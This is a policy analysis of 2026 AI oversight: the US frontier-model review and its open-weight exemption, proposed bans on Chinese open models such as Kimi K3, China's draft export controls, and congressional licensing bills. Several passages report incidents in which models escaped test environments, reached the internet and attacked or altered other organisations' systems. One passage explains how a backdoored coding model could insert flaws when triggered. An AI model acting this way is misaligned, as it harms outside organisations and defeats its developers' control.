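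Despite this pressure, the White House had not released the framework's text by mid-October. CBS News had reported on 10 September that it was still unreleased. On 6 October two Democratic senators demanded answers about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

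### Objections to the exemption

MacCarthy complains that the review leaves too much out. He opposes a ban on open models, but argues that any reason for the government to supervise closed models applies to open ones too. In his view, publishing weights is a business decision and should not excuse a company from reducing the risks.

MacCarthy's main example is Meta. The outside firm running a security test of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 made a configuration error that let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost a month after it had opened the model to other developers. At the time, it was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy thought it made no sense for the newer model to escape testing just because anyone would be able to download it.

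In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The exemption may have made no difference, since Ramkumar's sources doubted that Meta's models were advanced enough for the review even when closed. But under the reported framework, a company with a more capable model could also publish its weights without being asked for a test first, and it could not take them back if a problem were found later.

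Supporters of the exemption reply that testing is pointless when users can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones. This is his weakest argument, because a company that offers fine-tuning can still stop a customer who misuses it. A better answer is that the review should measure what an open model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. The NSA's benchmark tests ability, so it seems suited to this.

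The partner stage would also be more useful for open models than for closed ones, because it would give hospitals and utilities a head start. When a closed model goes on sale, its developer can still block obvious attacks while defenders fix the flaws that the model has found. Once an open model is released, attackers can use it with no filter. The order does not say how long the partner stage should last.

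MacCarthy also argues that the United States would have something to offer in talks with China if it required every model on its market, open or closed, American or Chinese, to meet its safety rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", which the administration probably did not intend. American open-weight developers get the same exemption, however, so the boost comes mainly at the expense of closed laboratories.

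The two sets of critics want changes that could conflict. If officials ended the exemption but kept the definition secret, a small open-weight developer would face a test it now avoids and would know less about it than OpenAI does. Published rules on coverage and timing would remove most of this conflict, even if the test questions stayed classified.

### The six complaints applied

*The line does not follow risk.* This is a fair criticism of the exemption but a much weaker one of the benchmark. A test of hacking ability is a better guide to cyber risk than training compute, though it does not measure biological risk. Requiring a model to be "state-of-the-art" causes a further problem because the threshold rises as the best models improve. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking. If that gap held, open models would match July's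 best closed models between November 2026 and February 2027, although AISI warned against assuming it would. By then the best closed models would have improved, so an open model as capable as one that officials had thought worth reviewing in July might not qualify for review, even without the exemption.

The rule deliberately treats open and closed models with the same score differently. This inequality is mostly theoretical until an open model reaches the threshold. It will then be harder to defend, because the exempt model will be the one nobody can withdraw. The benefits of openness could justify a lighter review, but they do not obviously justify having none.

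*Officials decide without a stated standard.* The clearest case came in June, when the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models 50 days before the framework was due. No public document explains what a model had to do, or stop doing, for the suspension to be lifted. OpenAI's clearance in July also lacked a public standard. The framework may have made the standard clearer to the companies that have read it, but "state-of-the-art" is so vague that officials still have a great deal of discretion.

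Nobody disputes that the criterion is secret. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU AI Act, whose criteria are public. A closed developer can ask the government whether a particular model is covered, which helps once the model is finished or nearly finished. This is less useful to a company deciding a year ahead what to build, and it doesn't help researchers judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

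*The evidence is secret.* The order made this worse. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had been publishing its evaluations, and OpenAI had wanted it to lead the reviews instead of the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. CAISI later published its tests of Kimi K3, so the pause either was short or did not cover Chinese models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the administration had asked staff at the centre, by then renamed, to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the independence of its future publications.

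*Officials give no reasons.* The order does not require the NSA to explain a designation, and it offers no appeal. It also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days. Anthropic must have learned something about the government's concerns, since the two worked together on a remedy. Its customers had much less information, as did competitors whose own models might have the same fault.

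## July to November 2026: Washington weighs barring Chinese open models, and Beijing drafts export limits

On 16 July 2026, nearly three weeks before the White House briefed companies on its review framework, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model so far. Within a week, a White House official had accused Moonshot of using banned chips and copying an American model, and the administration was discussing how to keep Chinese open models away from American users. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. In October, the Chinese government proposed its own controls on exporting advanced models.

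K3 did best at programming. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that it took first place on Frontend Code Arena, a leaderboard for web-page code, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It also beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests of coding and agent work, at roughly 40% lower cost. CAISI and AISI found that it led other open models in hacking but was well behind the best American ones.

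Few people can run K3 at home. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Most users therefore need their own data centre or access to someone else's. But they may not need American chips. Feng reports that Alibaba's cloud unit had made a system with its own processors compatible with K3, and that a platform using Huawei chips could also run it.

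### The allegations against Moonshot

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusations in a post on X. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that he alleged Moonshot had bought servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, meaning it had trained K3 on Fable's answers.

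The chip allegation is specific, but outsiders have little to check it against because Moonshot has not disclosed what it trained K3 on. The timing casts doubt on the distillation allegation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to matter in training K3. Anthropic also disabled Fable 5 for every customer on 12 June, which would have interrupted any distillation from it. Neither point rules out distillation from older American models, though Moonshot denies having distilled K3 from any other model.

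Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the administration about the remedy and thought the United States should embrace Chinese AI, not ban it. Nvidia has an interest in this because it sells chips to people who run open models as well as to people who train closed ones.

If both allegations are true, Moonshot broke export rules and another company's terms of service, which might justify penalties. But neither violation would make K3 more dangerous to the public, because a copy of K3 can do the same things whichever chips Moonshot used.

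### What officials considered

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "open source is not open season on American IP". He also said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories that publish open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Officials discussed several measures:

- **The Entity List.** This is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. The department had considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025.
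- **Emergency powers.** After declaring a national emergency, the president can block business with foreign companies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.
- **A procurement bar.** Government systems could not use Chinese models.
- **Warnings and pressure.** Intelligence agencies and financial regulators could send letters advising companies against Chinese models, and congressional committees could summon companies that use them.
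- **Disclosure.** Companies could face new disclosure requirements.

The Entity List is an odd choice for open weights because it controls what Americans send to a foreign company, and someone who downloads K3 from an American website sends Moonshot nothing. Just Security calls it "puzzling" to apply export controls to what American companies buy or use from abroad. SiliconANGLE nonetheless describes a listing as an effective ban on using a laboratory's models without a licence. A listing could still have a large effect, because cautious companies avoid anything connected with a listed organisation. It would also make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology.

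In principle, emergency powers are a better fit because they can cover purchases from abroad. They would clearly apply to a contract with Moonshot for paid access to K3. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from the emergency law, and it is unclear whether that exemption covers weights that anyone can download for free.

Official warnings could be the most arbitrary measure on the list, even though they look mild. A bank that gets a letter from its regulator about Chinese models will probably stop using them, whether or not the letter has legal force. The regulator would not have to write a rule, hear objections or publish its evidence, and Moonshot would have no decision to challenge in court. A warning is useful if it describes a fault that users can look for, but one that gives only the developer's nationality works as a ban without the procedures a ban would require.

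By mid-October the administration had neither put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on the practice, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhou describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences by companies. Anthropic, for example, said in October that it had found industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. It stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. A general ban was still hypothetical on 4 November, when Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

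### Four reasons for a ban

People who want to restrict Chinese open models give several reasons, often in the same breath. Each one calls for a different measure.

| Reason | Measure that fits | Measure that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could misuse the model | Tests before release, in every country that can build such models | A ban on use by American businesses |
| The model may contain a hidden backdoor | A bar on use in sensitive systems, with published findings where possible | Penalties for distillation |
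| The United States may come to depend on China | Support for other open models, and a second supplier for critical systems | A sudden ban on models already in use |
| American companies need protection from copying | Trade cases, contract claims and technical defences | National-security emergency powers |

**Misuse.** Officials cited cybersecurity when they revived the idea of a ban in July, according to *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026). In a statement Anthropic published later that month, Dario Amodei agreed that open weights may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them "does nothing to address this risk", because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is right about deliberate attacks, since a criminal gang could still use K3 after a hospital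 stopped using it. An American open model with the same abilities would be just as useful to the gang, so the developer's nationality doesn't affect this risk.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. A coding model might write sound programs for most users but insert a security flaw when a user's files mention a certain defence contractor. The developer's nationality matters more in this case, because a government can put pressure on companies in its own territory. Kratsios did not accuse Moonshot of planting a backdoor, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Chinese models do have political constraints trained into their weights. Testers can find those constraints fairly easily by asking about politics, but they could miss a backdoor if they did not know its trigger.

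Running the weights on an isolated computer stops a model from sending data to China, but not from writing bad code. Barring Chinese models from weapons systems or power-grid controls is therefore defensible even without proof of a backdoor. Barring a company from using K3 to draft advertisements is much harder to justify.

Many American companies have built products on Chinese open models, which are cheap and capable. Open weights protect these companies better than a subscription would, because a developer such as Moonshot cannot switch off a downloaded copy. The companies would still lose out if the next version were never released, but an immediate ban would do more damage because it would also take away the version they already use. The government could instead require operators of critical systems to show that they can switch models, and it could help other developers offer comparable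 ones.

**Protection of American companies.** If Moonshot copied Fable, Anthropic has a grievance. Just Security argues that it should be heard by the International Trade Commission, an American agency that can bar imports that infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. The company making the complaint has to present evidence, and the accused company can answer it. Officials using national-security powers could skip most of this. However, a model's answers may not be anyone's intellectual property. A complaint about distillation might then be only a contract claim for breach of the terms of service.

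Just Security goes further and calls it a "smokescreen for protectionism" to describe Chinese open models as too risky but American ones as safe. The charge is strong when officials cite misuse, because the risk of misuse doesn't depend on where a model comes from. The administration also weakened its case in August by exempting American open models even from its voluntary review. The charge is weaker against a narrow procurement bar based on fear of backdoors, because the developer's government is relevant to that risk. Officials could largely refute the charge by stating which of the four reasons they are relying on and limiting the measure to what that reason justifies.

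### What a ban could reach

If the government banned Chinese open models on 1 December 2026, more than four months after Moonshot published K3's weights, Hugging Face would have to remove the weights. Cloud companies would have to stop hosting K3, including for an American start-up that uses it to answer customers' questions. The start-up would probably obey the ban, since its customers, insurers and investors would ask whether it had. Banks, hospitals and government contractors would probably obey too. Moonshot could no longer openly sell access to Americans.

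The ban would have almost no effect on an attacker abroad with a copy from July, and it would not stop foreign websites from offering the file. An American who kept a private copy would be hard to detect, though K3's size would make it expensive to use without a cloud company. A ban on hosting is therefore more effective for very large models than for small ones that run on a laptop. People could still distill K3 into smaller models and share them.

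Officials would also have to decide whether altered copies counted as Chinese models, for example if the start-up fine-tuned K3 and published the result under its own name. They would face the same question about an American model trained partly on K3's answers. If the definition were narrow, people could escape the ban by changing a model slightly and renaming it, but a broad definition would cover many products whose makers may not know what went into them.

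Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce risk after a model is published if they apply at the right chokepoints. For a model of K3's size, the most obvious chokepoint is cloud hosting. But American controls affect only use that passes through an American chokepoint, and K3 becomes easier to run elsewhere as developers adapt it to Chinese chips.

A ban would mainly hurt people who obey the law. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary, argues that it would put American researchers at a disadvantage while developers elsewhere continued to use the models. The commentary also warns that a ban could damage talks with Beijing on AI safety. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, which a ban could put at risk.

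### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published the weights, technology companies released the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Just Security counts 179 original signatories, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and give start-ups and researchers more computing power.

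The letter, as Microsoft published it, does not mention China. It defends open weights in general and calls for the United States to lead in them, so it is a weaker argument against the July proposals than its list of signatories suggests. An official could agree with all of it and still want to ban Chinese models, expecting American ones to replace them. A better argument against a ban is that many American companies were using Chinese models because they were good and cheap, and would lose them before comparable American ones existed.

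The signatories also defend distillation as a common way to improve and check models, and ask the government not to confuse it with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. Amodei agrees that targeted legal measures are the right response, but he is more alarmed about the scale. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need.

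Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without addressing his main concerns. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. Whether the weights are open hardly affects that risk. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army, which no American import rule could affect. He wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.

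Webster suggests that Chinese companies publish weights partly because they have too few chips to serve all their users while training the next model. If so, tighter chip controls would slow these companies down but also give them another reason to let other people run their models, an incentive Amodei does not discuss.

Amodei also disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects wide access to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. This is a forecast, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit for novices from the models of mid-2025. But the signatories offer no evidence about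 biology either. They argue from software, where defenders can often fix a flaw as soon as they learn of it.

Just Security suspects that Anthropic's position is an indirect way to remove its main open-weight competitors. Under this reading, the government would approve American and European open models and ban Chinese ones based on unproven allegations of distillation. Anthropic would benefit from that. But Amodei explicitly rejects banning American businesses from using Chinese models, so the charge attributes to him a policy he argued against. The charge is stronger against his call for "policy interventions" to deter distillation, because he does not say what they should be or what proof they should require.

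Nvidia signed the letter, and Huang shared it with the comment that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Few people in this debate would disagree, but a general endorsement of open models does not settle the harder question of whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

Another argument for open weights is about ownership and has little to do with American leadership. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post replying to the letter, observes that only an open model can belong to its user, though the same independence removes the gatekeeper who could stop a criminal. People who care most about ownership would lose a good deal from a ban on Chinese models, even if American closed models were better and just as cheap.

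### Testing instead of a ban

Just Security agrees with Amodei that safety tests should be mandatory for capable models, both open and closed. It would also bar any model from the American market unless it passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Officials could withdraw an approved model if later tests found a fault. Chinese and American models would face the same tests.

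This answers the complaint about unequal treatment better than a ban does, because how a model is treated would depend on what it can do. Testing foreign open models is also feasible. CAISI and AISI examined K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights. China could hardly object in principle, since it already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit a model to its internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. That review mainly enforces censorship, but it sets a precedent for a government imposing conditions on access to its market.

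Closed models need testing as well. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Just Security mentions a report by Anthropic that its models had escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations. The companies discovered these incidents only days or weeks later. A rule that applied only to Chinese open models would not have covered any of them.

The proposal's weakness is its penalty, withdrawal from the American market, which would have the same limited effect as a ban. A Chinese company that failed the test would lose American customers and hosting, but it could still publish its weights, and attackers everywhere could use the model. Just Security expects testing to reduce the risk "to a manageable level". That seems too optimistic for open weights unless the test comes before publication and the developer is bound by the result.

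Amodei recognises this. He writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because it has as much to fear from them as anyone. Just Security favours testing by a neutral international agency. Neither explains how to verify that a government has tested a model honestly, or what would happen if the United States and China disagreed about a result.

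Tests in the United States would still be useful without such an agreement. American users would learn about faults, and defenders would learn what attackers were about to get. The tests might also catch some backdoors, though no test could be guaranteed to find every one.

### Beijing's October draft

Until October, China let its companies publish their best models. Webster argues that this was a choice, because the government could have stopped them by legal or other means. Open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and helped start-ups attract investors and staff. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because internet users in China have to identify themselves and the government watches the platforms closely. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change it. In July, President Xi Jinping called for both openness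 and "security and controllability", and Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

Earlier, on 22 July, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported that the Chinese government was considering controls on AI and chip technology, and on foreign takeovers of advanced start-ups. The case of Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent, explains the interest in takeovers. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The Chinese magazine Southern Window (2026) describes the affair as an important influence on the new controls.

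On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biotechnology and solar power. Companies may not export a banned technology at all and need a licence for a restricted one. A large model falls under restriction if it meets **any one** of three tests, as Southern Window sets them out:

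1. Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The draft would also ban the export of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. For AI agents, one test for restriction is whether an agent can split a job into at least 20 successive steps with at least 80% accuracy and carry out those steps with at least 90% success. Another is whether at least 60 agents can work together at a set standard. The draft would ban the export of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work if they performed well enough.

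China's draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that helps find software flaws. A commerce ministry spokesperson gave the reasons in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), saying that non-state groups could use some of these technologies to attack infrastructure and defence systems. The spokesperson also said that most of the new entries had specific technical limits, so companies would know what the rules covered, and that the ministries would remove outdated technologies from the list.

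### Kimi K3 under the three tests

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% above the size limit. Its size alone would make it a restricted technology if Moonshot had kept the weights private.

The compute test is less certain, because it depends on how many parameters work on each token. Suppose Moonshot trained K3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V3. If all 2.8 trillion parameters were active, the usual formula would give:

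6 × (2.8 × 10^12) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is well above the limit. If K3 used the same share of its parameters as DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5%, 154 billion would be active and total training compute would be about 1.4 × 10^25, well below the limit. With that many active parameters, Moonshot would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The size test makes this calculation unnecessary for K3 and is much easier to check, since anyone can count the parameters in a published file.

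K3 would pass the ranking test on Frontend Code Arena, where it came first. On a ranking of hacking ability, the result might depend on how many versions of the leading American models officials counted. Developers need to know which ranking applies, but neither Southern Window nor Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, names one for the test.

Southern Window applied the tests to other Chinese models as well:

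| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Weights already public? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | None on the published version |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Yes | None on the published version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Yes | None on the published version |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Controls apply if the model itself goes abroad |

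The ranking test would cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro even though the size test would not, so the draft can apply to a strong model that is relatively small. In that respect it improves on the compute thresholds in American and European law, which DeepSeek-V3 fell below. But the size test would require a licence for a weak model with 2.1 trillion parameters, and a developer could avoid that test by designing a model with 1.9 trillion.

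The ranking test is relative, so a closed Chinese model that ranks ninth in November could drop to twelfth in December and escape restriction without having changed. Such a test makes more sense as a way to keep China's best technology at home than as protection against hackers.

### Would a first release qualify as public?

The ministries would exclude technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so the exclusion covers them. It presumably does not cover Moonshot's unpublished work, such as training methods it has not disclosed.

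An unpublished model is not yet in the public domain, and putting its weights on a site that foreigners can use moves restricted technology out of China, which is the ministry's own test for an export. The first release would therefore need permission. But the spokesperson said that publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, which would let companies export almost as soon as they file the paperwork. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the draft, with models already open outside the controls and future open releases eligible for automatic licences.

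If Moonshot built a successor with 3 trillion parameters, it would apply for an automatic licence, publish the weights and then rely on the exclusion for any further copying. The controls would apply only once, before publication, because they could have no effect after it.

Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, writing for the state news agency Xinhua, report how the ministry would treat other ways of offering a restricted model abroad:

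| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other online service | Outside the controls on model exports |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls on model exports |
| The developer's own cloud service overseas | Controlled, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installation on a foreign customer's machines | Controlled |

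Under the draft, a Chinese company needs an ordinary licence to install private weights for one foreign bank but gets an automatic licence to release its weights to the whole world. This is strange if the aim is to prevent misuse. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule also treated published weights more leniently than private ones. The draft makes more sense as a way to keep control of valuable technology and the companies that own it. Published weights are no longer secret, so there is less left to protect, and China gains influence when its models are widely used.

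The ban on technology for generating malicious code could change this. If officials decided it covered general models with hacking abilities like K3's, they could forbid the release of those models altogether. If it covers only specialised hacking tools, it would not apply to the models most widely useful for hacking. Which reading applies matters more to a developer planning an open release than the exact parameter limit.

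The automatic licence also gives the government advance notice. Catherine Thorbecke's opinion article in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. That power strengthens the argument in Washington about dependence, at least for future models. It also qualifies a common argument against American restrictions, that Chinese companies will publish equally capable models anyway, because they will do so only while their government allows it.

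The ministries took public comments until 15 November, but a registration rule took effect immediately. From 16 October until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. This includes exports already under way, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai before July about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

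The first registrations went quickly. On 22 October a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and could publish models and license them overseas. Stan notes that neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. Six days is a short wait for a company about to release a model, but both are prominent firms that the government has reason to favour. A refusal, or a long delay for a model with strong hacking abilities, would be better evidence of how automatic the licences are.

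## Late 2026: bills to license publication and the legal tests they face

China's draft catalogue would require companies to get a licence, usually an automatic one, before they publish a restricted model. American law has no such requirement, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had drafted three bills that would let the Commerce Department stop a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations, while the third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would have the government do it.

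None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September would have done so, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. All three are at an early stage, and any not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What the SAFE AI Act would require

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November. Targeted News Service dates their draft text to 2 December. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. A model would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce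 Department's testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models gained abilities and require people to oversee the work.

The bill targets "frontier" models. Neither the sponsors' announcement of the outline nor the summary by Hashim and colleagues gives the threshold for that term or mentions open weights. But publishing weights is the most complete form of external release, so on a plain reading the developer of a covered open model would have to pass the tests before uploading it.

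The sponsors base their case on this year's incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before wide release. A September letter to the Senate from advocacy groups, which ARI (2026) published, similarly argues that the government should set the standards because voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. The incidents all involved closed models, but the argument for testing before release is stronger for open ones, because officials cannot recall the weights after release.

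The most obvious objection to the bill is that it would end open-weight release in the United States. Whether it would depends mainly on what the safety standards require. If officials tested what a model can do with its safeguards removed, most open models would probably pass and only the most dangerous would fail. If the standards required monitoring users or being able to shut down every copy, no open model could pass, however harmless. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that safety proposals too often assume that a single company controls distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. He reports that open-source developers got California lawmakers to correct several such mismatches, but that this took technical and legal expertise. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still asking for comments, so its wording could change in the same way.

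The bill would also make developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms a third party. Suppose someone downloads an open model, fine-tunes it to manage servers, and the altered copy breaks into another company's network without anyone asking it to. If the original developer had to pay for harm done by every altered copy, it would face a risk it could neither limit nor insure. If only the person who altered the model had to pay, the victim might recover nothing, and the developer would have less reason to test what fine-tuning could do. A sensible middle course would hold the developer responsible for behaviour it could have found before release, and the person who altered the model responsible for behaviour they added.

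Liability for unintended actions would also do little about the deliberate misuse that most worries supporters of restriction, because a criminal who orders a model to attack a hospital intends the result. Unless the final text also covers deliberate misuse, only the bill's blocking power would address it.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the bill's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, routine testing would begin in September 2028. If open models keep trailing closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July 2026, they might well pass today's best closed models at hacking long before then. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but these would help with an open model only if officials learned of the danger before it was uploaded.

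### Two other standards for blocking a model

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to order the block.

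The bill's numbers resemble those in California's SB 53, which uses them to decide what companies must disclose, but they are much more demanding as a condition for stopping a release. "Imminent" is the hardest part to apply to open weights. If officials saw a 5% chance that someone would use a model to kill 10,000 people within three years, the expected toll would be 500 deaths, ten times the bill's figure. But a judge might well decide that an attack up to three years away was not imminent, and by the time it was, the weights would have been public for years.

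Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they tested could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. For an open model, that delay is safe only if the developer must withhold the weights in the meantime.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible for closed models, since the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's offline in June without going to court. It is less convincing for open models, because existing export rules generally do not cover published weights, so even a narrow blocking power would be new.

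Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as a translation of the company's existing proposals and said it did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company which circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

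Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Officials would only have to show that a model had a listed trait, whereas Anthropic's draft would require them to prove that the particular model was about to cause a disaster. This test is easier to enforce before a release and treats open and closed models alike, but it could also forbid a model that had a listed trait and posed little danger.

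### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts have not settled whether it protects model weights, and the closest precedents are two cases about encryption.

In the 1990s the government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and it counted posting the code online as export. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the rules because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. It held that programmers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another. The panel stressed that it was not declaring all software to be speech, and it left open the status of object code, the version that machines run.

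The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite *Bernstein*, but it does not bind courts in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code even though the code also performs a function. But it gave code only a middle level of protection. The government may regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. The government must also show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural".

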